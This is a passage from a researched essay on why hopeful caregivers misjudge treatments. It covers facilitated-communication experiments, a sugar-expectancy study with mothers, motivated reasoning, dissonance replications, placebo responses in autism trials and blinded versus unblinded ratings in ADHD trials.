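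The third experiment introduced a partner. Nineteen students each rested two fingers on a "yes" key and a "no" key, and a supposed fellow student laid two fingers on top. The experimenter told the partner to think of each answer without pressing, and told the participant to sense the partner's muscle movements and press accordingly. Both wore headphones, but the partner's tape contained no questions. Participants answered 87% of the easy questions correctly and on average credited the partner with 36% of the influence over the answers. The partner actually had no influence, but no participant chose zero, and six of the nineteen credited the partner with more than half.

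Sixty-six students then watched one of two versions of a television documentary about FC before doing the same task. The researchers had edited one to make FC look like an accepted innovation and the other to debunk it thoroughly. Students who saw the favourable version credited the partner with 41% of the influence, against 24% for those who saw the debunking. They were also more likely to report feeling a pulse in the partner's finger just before they responded. But the videos had no detectable effect on the number of correct answers, which reflected how much of their own knowledge the students put into them.

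Burgess and colleagues had likewise found that information about the controversy did not change what their students produced. A warning may therefore lead helpers to give their partner less credit without leading them to steer any less. Even the students who had just watched FC being discredited gave a quarter of the credit to a partner who had heard no questions.

In the last experiment, some students had no physical contact with the partner and only tried to imagine being that person. They answered 94% of the easy questions correctly and credited the partner with 32% of the influence on their answers, compared with 43% when there was touch. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. So people can make this error without touch, which matters for assisted spelling.

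The right answers in these partner experiments are weaker evidence than they look. Someone guessing what a fellow student would say to "Are there 15 months in a year?" would sensibly choose "no", and participants did answer more questions correctly when they assumed the partner knew the answers. A student who had been imagining another person might also reasonably say that the person "influenced" the result. The imaginary pulses are harder to explain in these ways. Burgess's students are also more like real facilitators, since they supported a supposedly disabled person and mostly credited her with everything. They had no evident reason to want her to be literate, so believing that she could be was enough for them to be mistaken about who was answering.

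### What mothers saw after "sugar"

The experiment closest to family life involved something the parents feared. For *Effects of sugar ingestion expectancies on mother-child interactions* (1994), Hoover and Milich recruited 35 boys aged five to seven whose mothers considered them "sugar sensitive". They told some randomly chosen mothers that their sons had just had a large dose of sugar, and told the others that their sons had received a placebo. In fact every boy received aspartame, an artificial sweetener. The researchers filmed each mother and son together and then questioned the mother.

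Mothers who believed their sons had been given sugar rated them as significantly more hyperactive. On film, these mothers stayed physically closer to their sons. They also criticised, looked at and talked to them more, though these last three differences were only trends. On several measures, the effect was stronger in mothers with a more rigid style of thinking.

Sugar itself probably does not explain what the mothers had noticed at home. *The effect of sugar on behavior or cognition in children* pooled 23 comparisons and found no reliable effect on any of 14 kinds of measure, although the reviewers could not exclude a small effect or one confined to some children. They suggest that parents believe strongly in the effect because they expect it and often see sugar and excitement together. For example, children often eat sugar at birthday parties, where they would be excited anyway.

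Because the mothers were randomly assigned what they heard, their expectations caused the difference in the ratings. As with the flower remedy for tantrums, the ratings cannot show whether the boys' behaviour changed or only their mothers' view of it. The films suggest how the behaviour could have changed, since a boy may fidget more when his mother hovers over him.

Mothers don't hope for their sons to be hyperactive, so the experiment separates expectation from desire better than most treatment studies can. It also suggests that an anxious overseer could see harm that a system isn't causing. But all these mothers already believed in sugar sensitivity, and the researchers gave them new information to act on. A parent with no opinion about sugar might have rated the boys quite differently.

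### When is the evidence enough?

What people want to believe affects when they stop looking for evidence. Motivated reasoning is reasoning that favours a conclusion the person wants to reach, and Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed one way it works in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). In their first experiment, as Decision Science News describes it, participants learned about a student by turning over cards. They stopped after a few cards if they disliked him, but if they liked him they kept going, looking for something that would let them say something nice.

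The participants required less evidence for a conclusion that suited them than for one that didn't. This difference is enough to mislead even someone who reads every card correctly. Suppose an AI app has no effect, and each day is equally likely to be good or bad. A father decides that the app works once good days outnumber bad days by two, but accepts that it fails only once bad days outnumber good days by six. The standard formula for a random walk gives him a 75% chance of deciding that the app works, 6 / (6 + 2), even if he records every day correctly. With the same threshold in both directions, his chance would be 50%.

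In her review *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), Ziva Kunda argues that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. A father can't easily persuade himself that a broken tablet is speaking, but he can decide that his daughter was tired on the days when the tablet made no sense, because sometimes she was. Kunda also distinguishes wanting a particular answer from wanting an accurate one. Wanting accuracy leads people to use the methods they consider most appropriate. Parents usually want both, since a child may lose years to something useless.

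### Effort, money and commitment

Caregivers who have paid for a treatment, driven to it every week and defended it to relatives have another reason to believe in it. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel discomfort when their actions and beliefs conflict, and they may reduce it by changing the belief. One prediction of the theory, called effort justification, is that people value something more the more unpleasant effort they have put into it. *The Effect of Perceived Effort on Reward Valuation* describes the classic 1959 experiment by Aronson and Mills. Women who wanted to join a discussion group read aloud sexual material that was either mildly or very embarrassing, then listened to the group discuss sexual behaviour in animals. The women who had read the more embarrassing material thought better of the group.

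Richard Eibach and Steven Mock tested a related idea on parents in *Idealizing parenthood to rationalize parental investments* (2011). The Association for Psychological Science's *The Bottom Line of Raising Kids* describes how eighty mothers and fathers read a government estimate that raising a child to eighteen costs more than $190,000. Half of them also read that grown children often support their ageing parents. The parents who had read only about the costs idealised parenthood more. Dissonance theory predicts this, because they had an expense to justify and no prospect of later support to justify it with. However, idealising parenthood is very different from misjudging a specific ability in one's own child, such as spelling.

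Wider support for dissonance theory has weakened. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced Compliance Paradigm* (2024) repeated one of the theory's best-known experiments with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Researchers told some students to write an essay in favour of higher tuition fees, and stressed to others that writing it was their choice. According to the theory, people who freely argue against their own view should feel more dissonance and change their minds more. The students given a choice did not change their minds more than those told to write, although both groups became less hostile to the fee increase than students who had written about something neutral.

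*When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) lists the earlier experiments of this type, many of which had between ten and twenty people in each condition. The replication, which Sleegers and colleagues worked on, analysed more than 1,200 per condition. Critics replied that the students without a choice had felt moderately free anyway, so both groups may have felt dissonance. The criticism is fair, but Sleegers and colleagues found nine earlier studies in which such students had felt even freer, and whose researchers had counted the results as support for the theory. They do not claim to have refuted the theory, but they complain that it allows people so many ways of reducing dissonance, such as deciding that the matter is trivial, that it may become impossible to refute.

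This failure involved essay-writing rather than effort, so it is only indirect evidence against effort justification. The evidence on effort itself is mixed. In *Sour grapes and sweet victories*, people squeezed for rewards, and how hard they squeezed had no consistent effect on how much they valued the items. However, the researchers had mostly dictated the force and warned against reading much into the result. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* describes research on effort justification in pigeons. If a pigeon prefers food it has worked harder for, that preference probably doesn't come from a wish to avoid looking foolish. Years of sacrifice plausibly make caregivers more committed to a treatment, but the experiments leave it uncertain how much, or whether dissonance is the reason.

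### Which errors need hope

*Why Ineffective Psychotherapies Appear to Work* (2014), by Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues, lists 26 ways a useless therapy can seem to work. It attributes the mistakes of therapists who rely on informal observation to four habits of thought, none of which requires a wish for the therapy to succeed. Naive realism is the assumption that the world is just as it appears. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and notice whatever fits a belief. Illusory causation is seeing cause and effect where there is only coincidence, and the illusion of control is overestimating one's own influence on events.

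The 26 causes fall into three groups, according to whether the client did not change at all, changed because of something outside the therapy, or changed because of something incidental to the therapy, such as attention. The table applies these groups to a family using an AI reading tutor that has no effect of its own. It lists what could mislead a neutral parent separately from what a parent's hope might add.

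| What happened to the child's reading | What could mislead a neutral parent | What hope might add |
|---|---|---|
| It did not improve | The parent remembers last term as worse than it was | The parent stops checking after two good evenings |
| It improved for another reason | The child is a year older, or has a better teacher | The parent never asks what else has changed |
| It improved because of something incidental to the tutor | The child now spends half an hour a day with a book and an adult | The parent is more cheerful and patient during lessons, and the child tries harder |

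Most of the middle column would still apply if the school replaced the parent with an assistant who had no stake in the tutor. Being impartial would not help the assistant separate the tutor's effect from the effect of the child growing a year older. A comparison with similar children who lack the tutor would help much more with that. A neutral observer would help with the right-hand column, particularly in deciding when to stop looking.

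Hope also pushes the errors in one direction. A neutral parent's faulty memory could make last term look better or worse than it was, so over many families these mistakes would partly cancel out. When every parent demands less evidence for good news than for bad, the mistakes add up. Regression to the mean is an exception, because it usually makes a new treatment look better than it is whether or not the observer is hopeful.

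Authorship errors do not fit neatly into Lilienfeld's list, because in these errors the overseer produces the behaviour that seems to show improvement. Hope isn't necessary for this error either. Another post by the FC critics, *Can facilitators NOT cue their clients, even if they wanted to?*, mentions ordinary explanations, such as doing too many things at once. A facilitator has to steady an arm or a board, watch the letters, remember the sentence so far and keep the person calm, which leaves little attention for what her own hand is doing.

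### From a laboratory hour to years of care

Because the researchers knew that the partner heard no questions and that the boys had no sugar, they could measure how wrong the participants were. Researchers can also assign beliefs at random, but they can't assign the hopes of a mother whose nine-year-old son has never spoken, and a $50 reward for answering randomly is a poor substitute for those hopes. Apart from the sugar study and the survey of parents' feelings about costs, the participants were mostly students dealing with strangers for an hour or less.

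Real stakes could make the errors larger, because the wish for good news is much stronger. They could also make people more careful, and parents know their children far better than any student knew the partner. The experiments do not show which influence is stronger, so neither 36% nor any other laboratory figure is a sound estimate for families.

Misplaced credit could also grow or shrink over time. Participants in the partner experiments saw no results, whereas real facilitators watch sensible words appear on a screen. Wegner and colleagues expect this feedback to strengthen facilitators' belief, and think it might have increased the misplaced credit they measured.

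But experience can also correct a mistake. They give the example of a parent who helps a small child dress and comes away thinking that the child put on the mittens. The next time, the child has to try alone and can't, and the surprised parent discovers the mistake. A child with a facilitator at every session may never have to try alone.

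## Trials in which caregivers rated a placebo or no treatment at all

Drug trials, unlike treatment at home, include periods when a child is known to have received nothing that could work. Any improvement that parents report during such a period cannot be due to the treatment. Autism researchers have recorded many of these improvements, mostly while testing drugs that turned out not to help.

### Eight weeks without a treatment

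*Parent perceptions may contribute to placebo problem in autism* (Zeliadt, 2017) describes a study in which Rebecca Jones, Catherine Lord and colleagues tested whether parents could keep wearable sensors on autistic children for eight weeks, the usual length of a drug trial. Twenty parents came to a clinic in New York, filled in five questionnaires and learned to use a speech recorder and a wristband. At home, they used a smartphone to answer questions about their child's behaviour. After eight weeks, they returned and filled in the questionnaires again. The children continued any treatment they were already having, and the researchers added no new treatment.

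*Placebo-like response in absence of treatment in children with Autism* (2017) reported that problem behaviours fell by 29% on the Aberrant Behavior Checklist, a caregiver questionnaire that covers irritability, hyperactivity and similar difficulties. Scores on the Social Responsiveness Scale, which measures social and communication difficulties, improved by 7%. At least 80% of the parents reported improvement on these two questionnaires.

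The researchers had also filmed each child playing with an assistant for twelve minutes at the beginning and end of the study. Clinicians who did not know the study's purpose rated the videos and found no significant change in the children's autistic features. The clinicians and parents were judging different things, so these ratings do not show that the parents imagined the improvement. The parents' largest changes were in hyperactivity, irritability and inappropriate speech, and a child who screams at bedtime may play quietly with a friendly adult for twelve minutes. The parents had reported only a small change in social difficulties, which were closer to what the clinicians rated. Lord said the team did not know whether "the kids changed a little or if the parents just thought they changed".

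The smartphone answers are a better reason for doubt. They covered irritability and disruptive behaviour as the weeks passed and showed only a trend towards improvement. If the children had really become 29% less difficult, these answers should probably have shown more improvement. The other three questionnaires showed no significant change either. With twenty families and no comparison group, the 29% is a rough figure.

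These parents had no new treatment to raise their hopes, although some may have hoped that contact with a specialist clinic would help. They had attention from researchers, some training and a reason to watch their child closely. The Korean parents who scored their talking tablet every evening had all of these too, so some of the rise in their scores might have happened without the tablet.

### How large placebo responses are

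*Placebo response in pharmacological and dietary supplement trials of autism spectrum disorder* (Siafis, Çıray and colleagues, 2020) pooled 86 trials in which 2,360 people, most of them children, took a placebo. Social and communication difficulties improved by 0.32 standard deviations on average, repetitive behaviours by 0.23, and scores on scales covering autism as a whole by 0.36. About 19% of participants were rated at least "much improved" overall.

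If parents' hopes were the main cause of placebo responses, parents should report larger responses than clinicians do. Siafis and colleagues found a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations in this direction for social communication, but it was no longer significant after they adjusted for other trial features. For repetitive behaviours, clinicians tended to report the larger responses. In *Predictors of placebo response in pharmacological and dietary supplement treatment trials*, Masi, Lampit and colleagues (2015) predicted larger responses from caregivers but found the opposite in 25 sets of trial data. They suggested that clinicians may be enthusiastic about a promising drug, while the strain of caring may leave parents less optimistic.

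Clinicians' ratings, however, depend on parents' views. Many trials use the Clinical Global Impression, in which a clinician scores overall change on a seven-point scale. Luu, Province and colleagues (2020), in *Response to Placebo in Fragile X Syndrome Clinical Trials*, point out that the clinician relies mainly on what the caregiver reports. They pooled the placebo groups of eight trials in fragile X syndrome, an inherited condition that often involves autism. Several caregiver questionnaires improved significantly, but tests of participants' abilities, such as memory and attention, did not. The tests weaken this contrast, because each was used in only one trial and many such tests are so hard for people with intellectual disabilities that a real but modest gain would not change the score.

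Some trials begin with a placebo lead-in, in which every participant takes a placebo for a few weeks before the comparison starts. Guastella, Boulton and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of oxytocin nasal spray on social interaction in young children*, did this with 87 autistic children aged three to twelve. The researchers told families that their child was being randomly assigned to placebo or oxytocin, a hormone involved in social behaviour. Only the assessors knew that every child was getting placebo for the first three weeks.

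Boulton, Thapa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating placebo responses to intranasal oxytocin in autism*, analysed those three weeks. All the caregiver measures improved, with effect sizes from 0.19 to 0.65. On the Social Responsiveness Scale, 42 of the 87 children (48%) improved by at least ten points, which the researchers counted as a placebo response.

A ten-point improvement is a low threshold for counting a child as a placebo responder on this scale. The standard deviation of scores at the start of the trial was 25.47 points, and the researchers took the scale's retest reliability, the correlation between two scores for children who have not changed, to be 0.84. With those figures, the difference between an unchanged child's two scores has a standard deviation of 25.47 × √(2 × (1 − 0.84)), or about 14 points. Random variation alone would therefore make about a quarter of unchanged children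 look like placebo responders. But it would make about as many look worse, so something else must have lowered the average score from about 105 to 94.

The drop was steeper in a smaller trial, which tested the hormone pregnenolone. *Placebo Effect in Clinical Trials in Autism* (McGrath, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports that caregivers' ratings of irritability fell by 30% while 25 autistic people aged 14 to 24 spent a two-week lead-in on placebo. Ratings of hyperactivity, withdrawal, repetitive movements and inappropriate speech fell by similar amounts. A clinician recorded "no change" for 23 of the 25, but the clinician knew that everyone was taking placebo and had no reason to expect a change.

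McGrath and colleagues' effect size of 1.0 is not comparable with the averages in the meta-analysis by Siafis and colleagues, which are about a third as large. McGrath and colleagues' figure matches the average change divided by the spread of the changes, whereas Siafis and colleagues divided by the spread of the scores at the start, which is often larger.

Irritability scores fell by 30% when families received a placebo that, as far as they knew, might have been a promising drug. Scores for problem behaviours on the same checklist fell by 29% when families in the study by Jones and colleagues received nothing. The groups differed in age and length of study, and one figure covers only a single part of the checklist, so the close match is partly luck. Still, scores can evidently fall by that much when parents have no treatment to believe in.

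### Secretin

Secretin, a hormone doctors use to test how well the pancreas works, has inspired great hope in families of autistic children. In 1998 an autistic boy with chronic diarrhoea had an injection of it for this test. Days later his parents noticed that he could hold still and interact better with adults, according to PsychiatryOnline's *Secretin Studies Fail to Show Efficacy in Autism Treatment*. The registration of a later trial, Veeva's *Secretin for the Treatment of Autism*, mentions an early report, without a comparison group, of three autistic patients who improved dramatically after secretin.

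The boy was three, and his story reached the news media. According to NICHD's *Study Shows Secretin Fails to Benefit Children with Autism*, an announcement by the American government institute that paid for much of the research, the price of secretin then soared, and many experts believed that thousands of children had received the hormone. Laboratory tests reportedly found that some preparations parents had bought contained no secretin. Some parents saw dramatic improvement, others saw none, and a few thought their child had got worse. Presumably nearly all had hoped it would work, so hope did not guarantee a favourable verdict.

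Adrian Sandler, James Bodfish and colleagues published the first controlled trial of secretin for autism in December 1999. They injected 28 autistic children once with synthetic secretin and another 28 with salt water, then assessed them after one day, one week and four weeks. Secretin did no better than salt water on any of the 16 measures of behaviour. Both groups improved by similar amounts on six of them.

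After the trial, 69% of the parents said they were still interested in secretin for their child, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Single dose secretin no more effective than placebo for autism*. Some of them probably kept believing in the drug despite the evidence, but a parent who had read the paper carefully could have remained interested in good faith, because the researchers listed reasons for keeping an open mind. They had given one dose, followed the children for only four weeks and used a synthetic hormone, whereas most of the famous cases involved secretin from pigs. They also thought that children with some other subtype of autism might conceivably respond. Remaining interested is also a weaker commitment than deciding to buy the drug.

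Later trials addressed most of those reasons. Researchers at the University of Washington randomly assigned 85 children to one of two types of secretin or a placebo, and neither type reduced symptoms more than the placebo did. Esch and Carr reviewed 17 studies of about 600 children that tried different forms, doses and intervals. Twelve of the 13 placebo-controlled studies found no advantage for secretin. Continued interest in secretin was by then much harder to defend than it had been in 1999.

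The researchers disagreed about why children on placebo had seemed to improve. Sandler thought parents were "extremely invested in the possibility of new treatments", as California Healthline's *AUTISM* quotes him, and were looking for subtle improvements in children whose behaviour varied from day to day anyway. Bodfish suspected that early optimism had led clinicians and caregivers to see improvements that had not happened. Geraldine Dawson, of the Washington team, argued that expecting a treatment to work can produce real change. Each explanation is plausible, but the trials compared secretin with placebo and were not designed to decide between them.

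### Hope and expectation

Sandler's explanation involves both expectation and hope, which are easy to confuse. An expectation is a belief about how likely something is, while a hope is a wish for something that seems at least possible. A mother may give a new treatment a one-in-twenty chance of working and still want it to work more than she wants anything else. A leaflet about the odds might help if her expectation distorts her judgement, but if her hope does, she could believe the leaflet and still see what she hopes to see.

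Aran, Harel and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of parents' expectations most directly, in *Mediators of Placebo Response to Cannabinoid Treatment in Children with Autism*, which followed up an Israeli trial of cannabis extracts for disruptive behaviour. Of 88 participants with enough results from their weeks on placebo, 19 had responded to it, meaning they had improved by a set amount on at least two of four measures. The researchers emailed the parents a 29-item questionnaire and received 67 replies, including 13 about children who had responded to placebo. They had predicted that more optimistic parents would report more improvement, but found no association between parents' expectations and the placebo response (p = 0.53).

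This is limited evidence against a simple story in which parents see whatever they expect to see. The parents filled in the questionnaire after the trial, and their memories of what they had expected may have changed. Only two of the fifteen items on the expectation scale asked directly whether they had believed the treatment might greatly help. Others asked whether they tended to see the glass as half full, or whether "natural" treatments were safer than chemical ones. With only 13 responders, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in expectation between the two groups of parents only if there was a large gap of nearly 0.9 standard deviations.

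Parents who enrol a child in a cannabis trial, give the oil for months and bring the child in for assessments probably all have high hopes. Comparing the most hopeful parents with the slightly less hopeful may therefore show little difference, even if hope affects all of them.

Boulton and colleagues also concluded that caregivers' beliefs had no influence on the placebo response, but the belief they measured was the caregiver's guess about which treatment the child had received. A parent who guessed placebo could still have hoped desperately for oxytocin. The lack of any link (p = 0.53 again) is still a little surprising, because parents who notice an improvement might be expected to conclude that the child got the real drug, which alone should have produced a link. After the later, randomised part of the trial, 23 of the 41 caregivers whose children had been on placebo guessed oxytocin,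 compared with 17 of the 45 whose children had received it. The difference could be due to chance, but the guesses plainly did not identify which children had taken the drug.

Two trials cited by Masi and colleagues suggest that caregivers' expectations do affect outcomes. In an earlier oxytocin trial with autistic adolescents, parents' beliefs affected the outcome whether or not the child had received the drug. In the other trial, caregivers under more strain reported smaller placebo responses, possibly because they were less hopeful. But the strained caregivers' children may have had difficulties that were less likely to improve, and a belief about a treatment can result from an apparent improvement as well as cause one. The randomised sugar experiment is still the stronger evidence, and two weak null results from treatment trials do not overturn it.

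None of these studies measured hope. Hawken and colleagues came closest to discussing it, after interviewing eleven caregivers from the bumetanide trials. Nearly every caregiver in the placebo group described some improvement, and the researchers suggested that families' hope might underlie a strong placebo-by-proxy effect, independent of what the families expected from the treatment. This is a reasonable guess, but they measured neither hope nor expectation. They also defined hope partly as the likelihood of a better future, which sounds much like expectation.

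The parents' reports do not fit the idea neatly. Parents of the children with milder communication difficulties had all hoped for better social skills, yet they reported the least improvement. Friendships and social engagement did not seem to improve substantially, but six of the eleven parents said their child had been calmer during the trial. If wanting an outcome were enough to see it, more of these parents should have seen their children making friends.

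Hope may have more influence where the facts are vaguer. Whether a child gets invited to a party is fairly easy to check, but "calmer" is open to interpretation. This would fit Kunda's point that people need a reasonable justification for believing what they want to believe. But the children may really have become calmer, a change that neither of the two main autism scales in the trials captured.

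Aran and colleagues recommend asking parents and children about their expectations before treatment starts. To separate hope from expectation, researchers would also have to ask parents how much they want the treatment to work. They would have to recruit some parents who do not want this very much, and few such parents are likely to volunteer.

### Did the children themselves respond?

The child's understanding was the only factor that predicted the placebo response in the cannabis trial. Of the 18 children who, according to their parents, could not understand what the treatment was for, one responded to placebo, compared with 12 of the 49 who could understand at least partly. A parent's wishful thinking should have the same effect whether or not the child understands the treatment, so the result suggests that some of the improvement came through the children, who may have tried harder or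 felt better because they knew they were getting help.

The numbers are too small for much confidence. A standard test comparing 1 in 18 with 12 in 49 gives a p value of about 0.16, so chance could easily produce a difference that large. Aran and colleagues obtained p = 0.037 by using the full range of comprehension scores, and the association remained after they adjusted for age and everyday functioning. But they tested eight possible influences. If none of the eight had an effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a one-in-three chance of at least one p value below 0.05. The parents also judged their children's understanding from memory, and those who had seen an improvement may have remembered their child as understanding more.

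Other trials give mixed support. Boulton and colleagues found larger placebo responses in children with higher cognitive ability. McGrath and colleagues found no link with IQ. Siafis and colleagues found no link with the proportion of participants who had an intellectual disability, though few trials had reported that proportion. A more able child might also respond for reasons other than understanding the treatment, such as noticing that the adults are in a better mood.

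Changes in the adults could affect the children. One parent told Hawken and colleagues, "if he is calm, I'm calm as well", and a calmer parent probably helps to calm the child too. A family that starts a trial may also keep a steadier routine and watch for what sets off an outburst. None of these trials put a blinded observer in the home, so they cannot show how much of the improvement came about this way.

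### Bad weeks and repeated forms

Several findings fit regression to the mean, which would occur even if caregivers had no hopes. To enter the pregnenolone trial, participants had to score at least 18 on the irritability scale that the researchers then used to measure improvement. Anyone who reached 18 only because of a bad fortnight was likely to score lower next time. Irritability also fell more in participants who started with higher scores. Parents who wanted a place in the trial may have described their child's difficulties at their worst, in which case hope would have exaggerated the first score rather than the later improvement in ratings.

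Verdes, Bhattachan and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of Placebo Response in the Study of Oxytocin in Autism*, tested whether demographic details, rating scales or medicines predicted improvement on placebo in a larger oxytocin trial. The only significant predictor was greater social withdrawal at the start. They note, however, that a trial of the antidepressant citalopram found larger placebo responses in children with milder symptoms.

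Severity is an imperfect guide to regression to the mean, which depends on whether a child is worse than usual for that child. A child whose difficulties are severe every week has no better average to return to. Aran and colleagues asked parents about this, and children whose condition had been worse than their average over the previous two years were somewhat more likely to respond to placebo (p = 0.053). Parents' ratings of disruptive behaviour also met the threshold for improvement more often when placebo came first in the trial (46% of children) than when it came second (23%). Families are most likely to be in a bad spell when they join, but they may also be most hopeful then, so this difference fits both regression and hope.

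Regression to the mean probably explains some of the drop in the oxytocin lead-in, and something else explains the rest. If we assume the same spread and reliability as before, a child's score typically varies by about 10 points around its usual level. For regression alone to produce an average fall of 11 points, families would have had to join, on average, when their child was in roughly the worst third of these ordinary ups and downs. That is possible, but it is a lot to assume, because the researchers did not describe any minimum score on this scale for entry.

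Guastella and colleagues write that the placebo effect dissipated during the following twelve weeks, but their figures show that scores mostly just stopped improving. Among children aged six to twelve who stayed on placebo, the average score fell from 106 to 89 in the lead-in, was 85 after the randomised phase, and was still 86 three months after the spray ended. If the first drop had come only from excitement about a new treatment, the scores should have climbed back as the excitement faded. The pattern looks more like a return to the children's usual level, or a lasting change in how parents filled in the form. The thirteen younger children on placebo changed much less at every stage.

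Filling in the same form repeatedly may change the answers by itself, as parents become familiar with the questions and learn from the researchers what counts as a symptom. A twelve-month trial of diet and supplements, *Comprehensive Nutritional and Dietary Intervention for Autism Spectrum Disorder*, partly tests this, because parents in its untreated group filled in many of the same questionnaires. On several of these, they reported improvements of less than 10%. Repeated forms and the passing of time therefore do not always produce a drop close to 29%. But these parents knew that other children were getting the treatment and theirs were not, and disappointment may have made their ratings less generous.

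Watching closely can also lead caregivers to report more problems. During the randomised part of Guastella and colleagues' trial, caregivers kept a daily diary of side effects. Eleven of the 48 children on placebo had problems that the investigators linked to the spray, such as thirst or a runny nose, compared with two of the 49 on oxytocin. Some of the spray's other ingredients may have irritated the children's noses, but both groups received those. Some parents may have recorded ordinary thirst and sniffles that they would otherwise have ignored, which would explain the extra reports on placebo better than a wish for good news would.

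Attention, bad timing and changed routines could therefore produce much of what these parents reported, and nobody has measured how much hope adds. Parents may correctly notice that their child is calmer but wrongly credit the spray, and they might keep giving it for years.

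## Studies comparing invested raters with blinded raters or instruments

The boys in the sugar experiment also wore motion sensors on their wrists. Czerniak and colleagues recount that mothers who believed their sons had taken sugar rated them as more hyperactive, but the sensors recorded less movement in those boys. A wrist sensor can't detect shouting or interrupting, so the mothers may have had some grounds for their ratings. But if the mothers' hovering changed how much the boys moved, it seems to have made them calmer.

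Researchers have similarly compared what people close to a treatment report with what a blinded rater or an instrument records, across many treatments.

### Six treatments for ADHD

The largest set of comparisons concerns attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Sonuga-Barke, Brandeis and colleagues (2013), in *Nonpharmacological Interventions for ADHD*, pooled 54 randomised trials of diets and psychological treatments for children aged three to eighteen. They calculated each treatment's effect twice, once from the ratings of the person closest to the treatment and once from those of the person least likely to know whether the child was receiving it. The closest rater was usually a parent, who often knew. The other rater could be an independent observer, a teacher if the treatment took place at home, or a parent if the trial had a convincing dummy treatment.

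The table gives the effect sizes, with the number of trials in brackets. Cognitive training consists of exercises for attention or memory, mostly on a computer. In neurofeedback, children watch a display of their brain activity and try to change it. The behavioural treatments mostly taught parents how to manage their child's behaviour.

| Treatment | Closest rater | Probably blinded rater |
|---|---|---|
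| Cutting out suspect foods | 1.48 (7) | 0.51 (5) |
| Removing artificial food colours | 0.32 (8) | 0.42 (8) |
| Fatty acid supplements | 0.21 (11) | 0.16 (11) |
| Cognitive training | 0.64 (6) | 0.24 (5) |
| Neurofeedback | 0.59 (8) | 0.29 (4) |
| Behavioural treatments | 0.40 (15) | 0.02 (7) |

According to the closest raters, all six treatments had statistically significant effects. According to the probably blinded raters, only removing food colours and taking fatty acids did. (The paper's abstract puts the largest diet effect at 0.48, but its charts and text both support 1.48.)

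The two neurofeedback figures can be turned into the share of the apparent benefit that disappears under blinding:

(0.59 − 0.29) / 0.59 = 0.51, or about half.

On a symptom scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, the closest raters would see treated children improve by 5.9 points more than the comparison group. Blinded raters would see a difference of 2.9 points, about half as much. For behavioural treatments, the difference would fall from 4 points with the closest raters to 0.2 with blinded raters, a drop of 95%.

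These percentages are less exact than they look. The plausible range for the blinded neurofeedback effect runs from −0.02 to 0.61, so the true loss could be anywhere from none of the benefit to all of it. The two columns also cover partly different trials, since four of the eight neurofeedback trials had no blinded rating. For the diets that cut out suspect foods, most of the drop came from leaving out two trials with very large effects. In one of them, a supposedly blinded paediatrician had relied partly on accounts from parents who knew about the diet.

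The results for food colours and fatty acids help to explain the gap. Most of these trials used a placebo, so the parents did not know what their child was getting either. As in trials of other treatments, the closest rater was often a parent and the blinded rater a teacher, yet the two columns barely differ. If parents noticed more than teachers, or were always more generous, the gap should have appeared here too. Its absence suggests that the gap in other trials comes more from knowing about the treatment than from being a parent. However, the comparison is not conclusive, because a food additive affects a child at school as well as at home, while a parent's new way of handling bedtime may affect the child only at home.

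### Neurofeedback after more trials

Researchers have kept testing neurofeedback, which resembles many AI products that families might buy as treatments because it combines a device, software and a plausible story about the brain. *EEG neurofeedback treatments in children with ADHD*, another meta-analysis, found an effect of 0.49 in parents' ratings and a non-significant 0.18 in teachers' ratings. Teachers did report a significant improvement of 0.30 in inattention.

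Westwood, Aggensteiner and colleagues (2025), in *Neurofeedback for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, had far more evidence, with 38 randomised trials and 2,472 participants, a few of them adults. In the 20 trials with probably blinded ratings of overall symptoms, the effect was 0.04, with a plausible range of −0.10 to 0.18. The raters closest to the treatment still reported effects of about 0.2. The team's 2013 analysis had only four blinded trials, which left a worthwhile benefit possible but unconfirmed, and the new range leaves very little room for one.

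Two results were more favourable, though barely significant. The blinded effect on symptoms was 0.21 in nine trials that followed well-established training procedures, and neurofeedback improved children's speed on mental tasks by 0.35. Westwood and colleagues doubt that the symptom improvement is large enough to matter to patients, and it did not appear when they analysed inattention and hyperactivity separately. They also found no relationship between whether a trial had shown that participants learned to control their brain activity and whether their symptoms improved, although only five trials were relevant to this question.

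Unblinded raters can still tell treatments apart. In seven trials that compared neurofeedback directly with methylphenidate, a stimulant drug, the closest raters reported more improvement with the drug, by 0.68 standard deviations. Families may have expected more from a drug, but many parents dislike the idea of medicating their children and would presumably have been pleased if neurofeedback had done better. Parents may recognise a large difference even if they are unreliable about whether a small one exists.

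A treatment can also improve something other than what parents hoped it would. *Cognitive Training for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* found that children improved on laboratory tests of working memory by about half a standard deviation. The closest raters reported an effect of 0.37 on ADHD symptoms, compared with 0.20 from blinded raters, and the effect on schoolwork was not significant. A parent who watches a child get better at a memory game could easily assume that the improvement extends to homework.

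### Therapies for young autistic children

Early autism therapies are harder to blind than pills because a parent who attends or gives the sessions knows what the child is getting. In *Project AIM* (2020), Sandbank, Bottema-Beutel and colleagues pooled studies of these therapies. When they counted all the studies, several types appeared to help. When they kept only randomised trials, and only outcomes that an assessor's knowledge of the treatment could not have biased, no type had a significant effect on any outcome. Excluding so much evidence makes real effects harder to detect, so this does not prove that the therapies failed.

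Their 2023 update covered about twice as much evidence and was more encouraging. Randomised trials now supported therapies that teach through play and everyday routines, particularly for social communication. The more cautiously worded conclusion about behavioural therapies was that they improved caregivers' perception of challenging behaviour. This means only that caregivers thought the children behaved better, though a parent could take it to mean that the behaviour itself had improved.

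### Lame dogs and a force plate

Like many dependents, animals cannot report on their own treatment, and they probably have no expectations about it. Veterinary researchers also have an instrument that autism researchers lack, the force plate, which is a floor sensor that measures how hard each leg presses down. A dog puts less weight on a leg that hurts.

*Caregiver placebo effect for dogs with lameness from osteoarthritis* (Conzemius and Evans, 2012) studied 58 arthritic dogs in the placebo group of a drug trial. Neither owners nor vets knew which dogs were getting the drug. Over 42 days, the force on the painful leg stayed about the same in 46 dogs, improved by at least 5% in seven and worsened by at least 5% in five.

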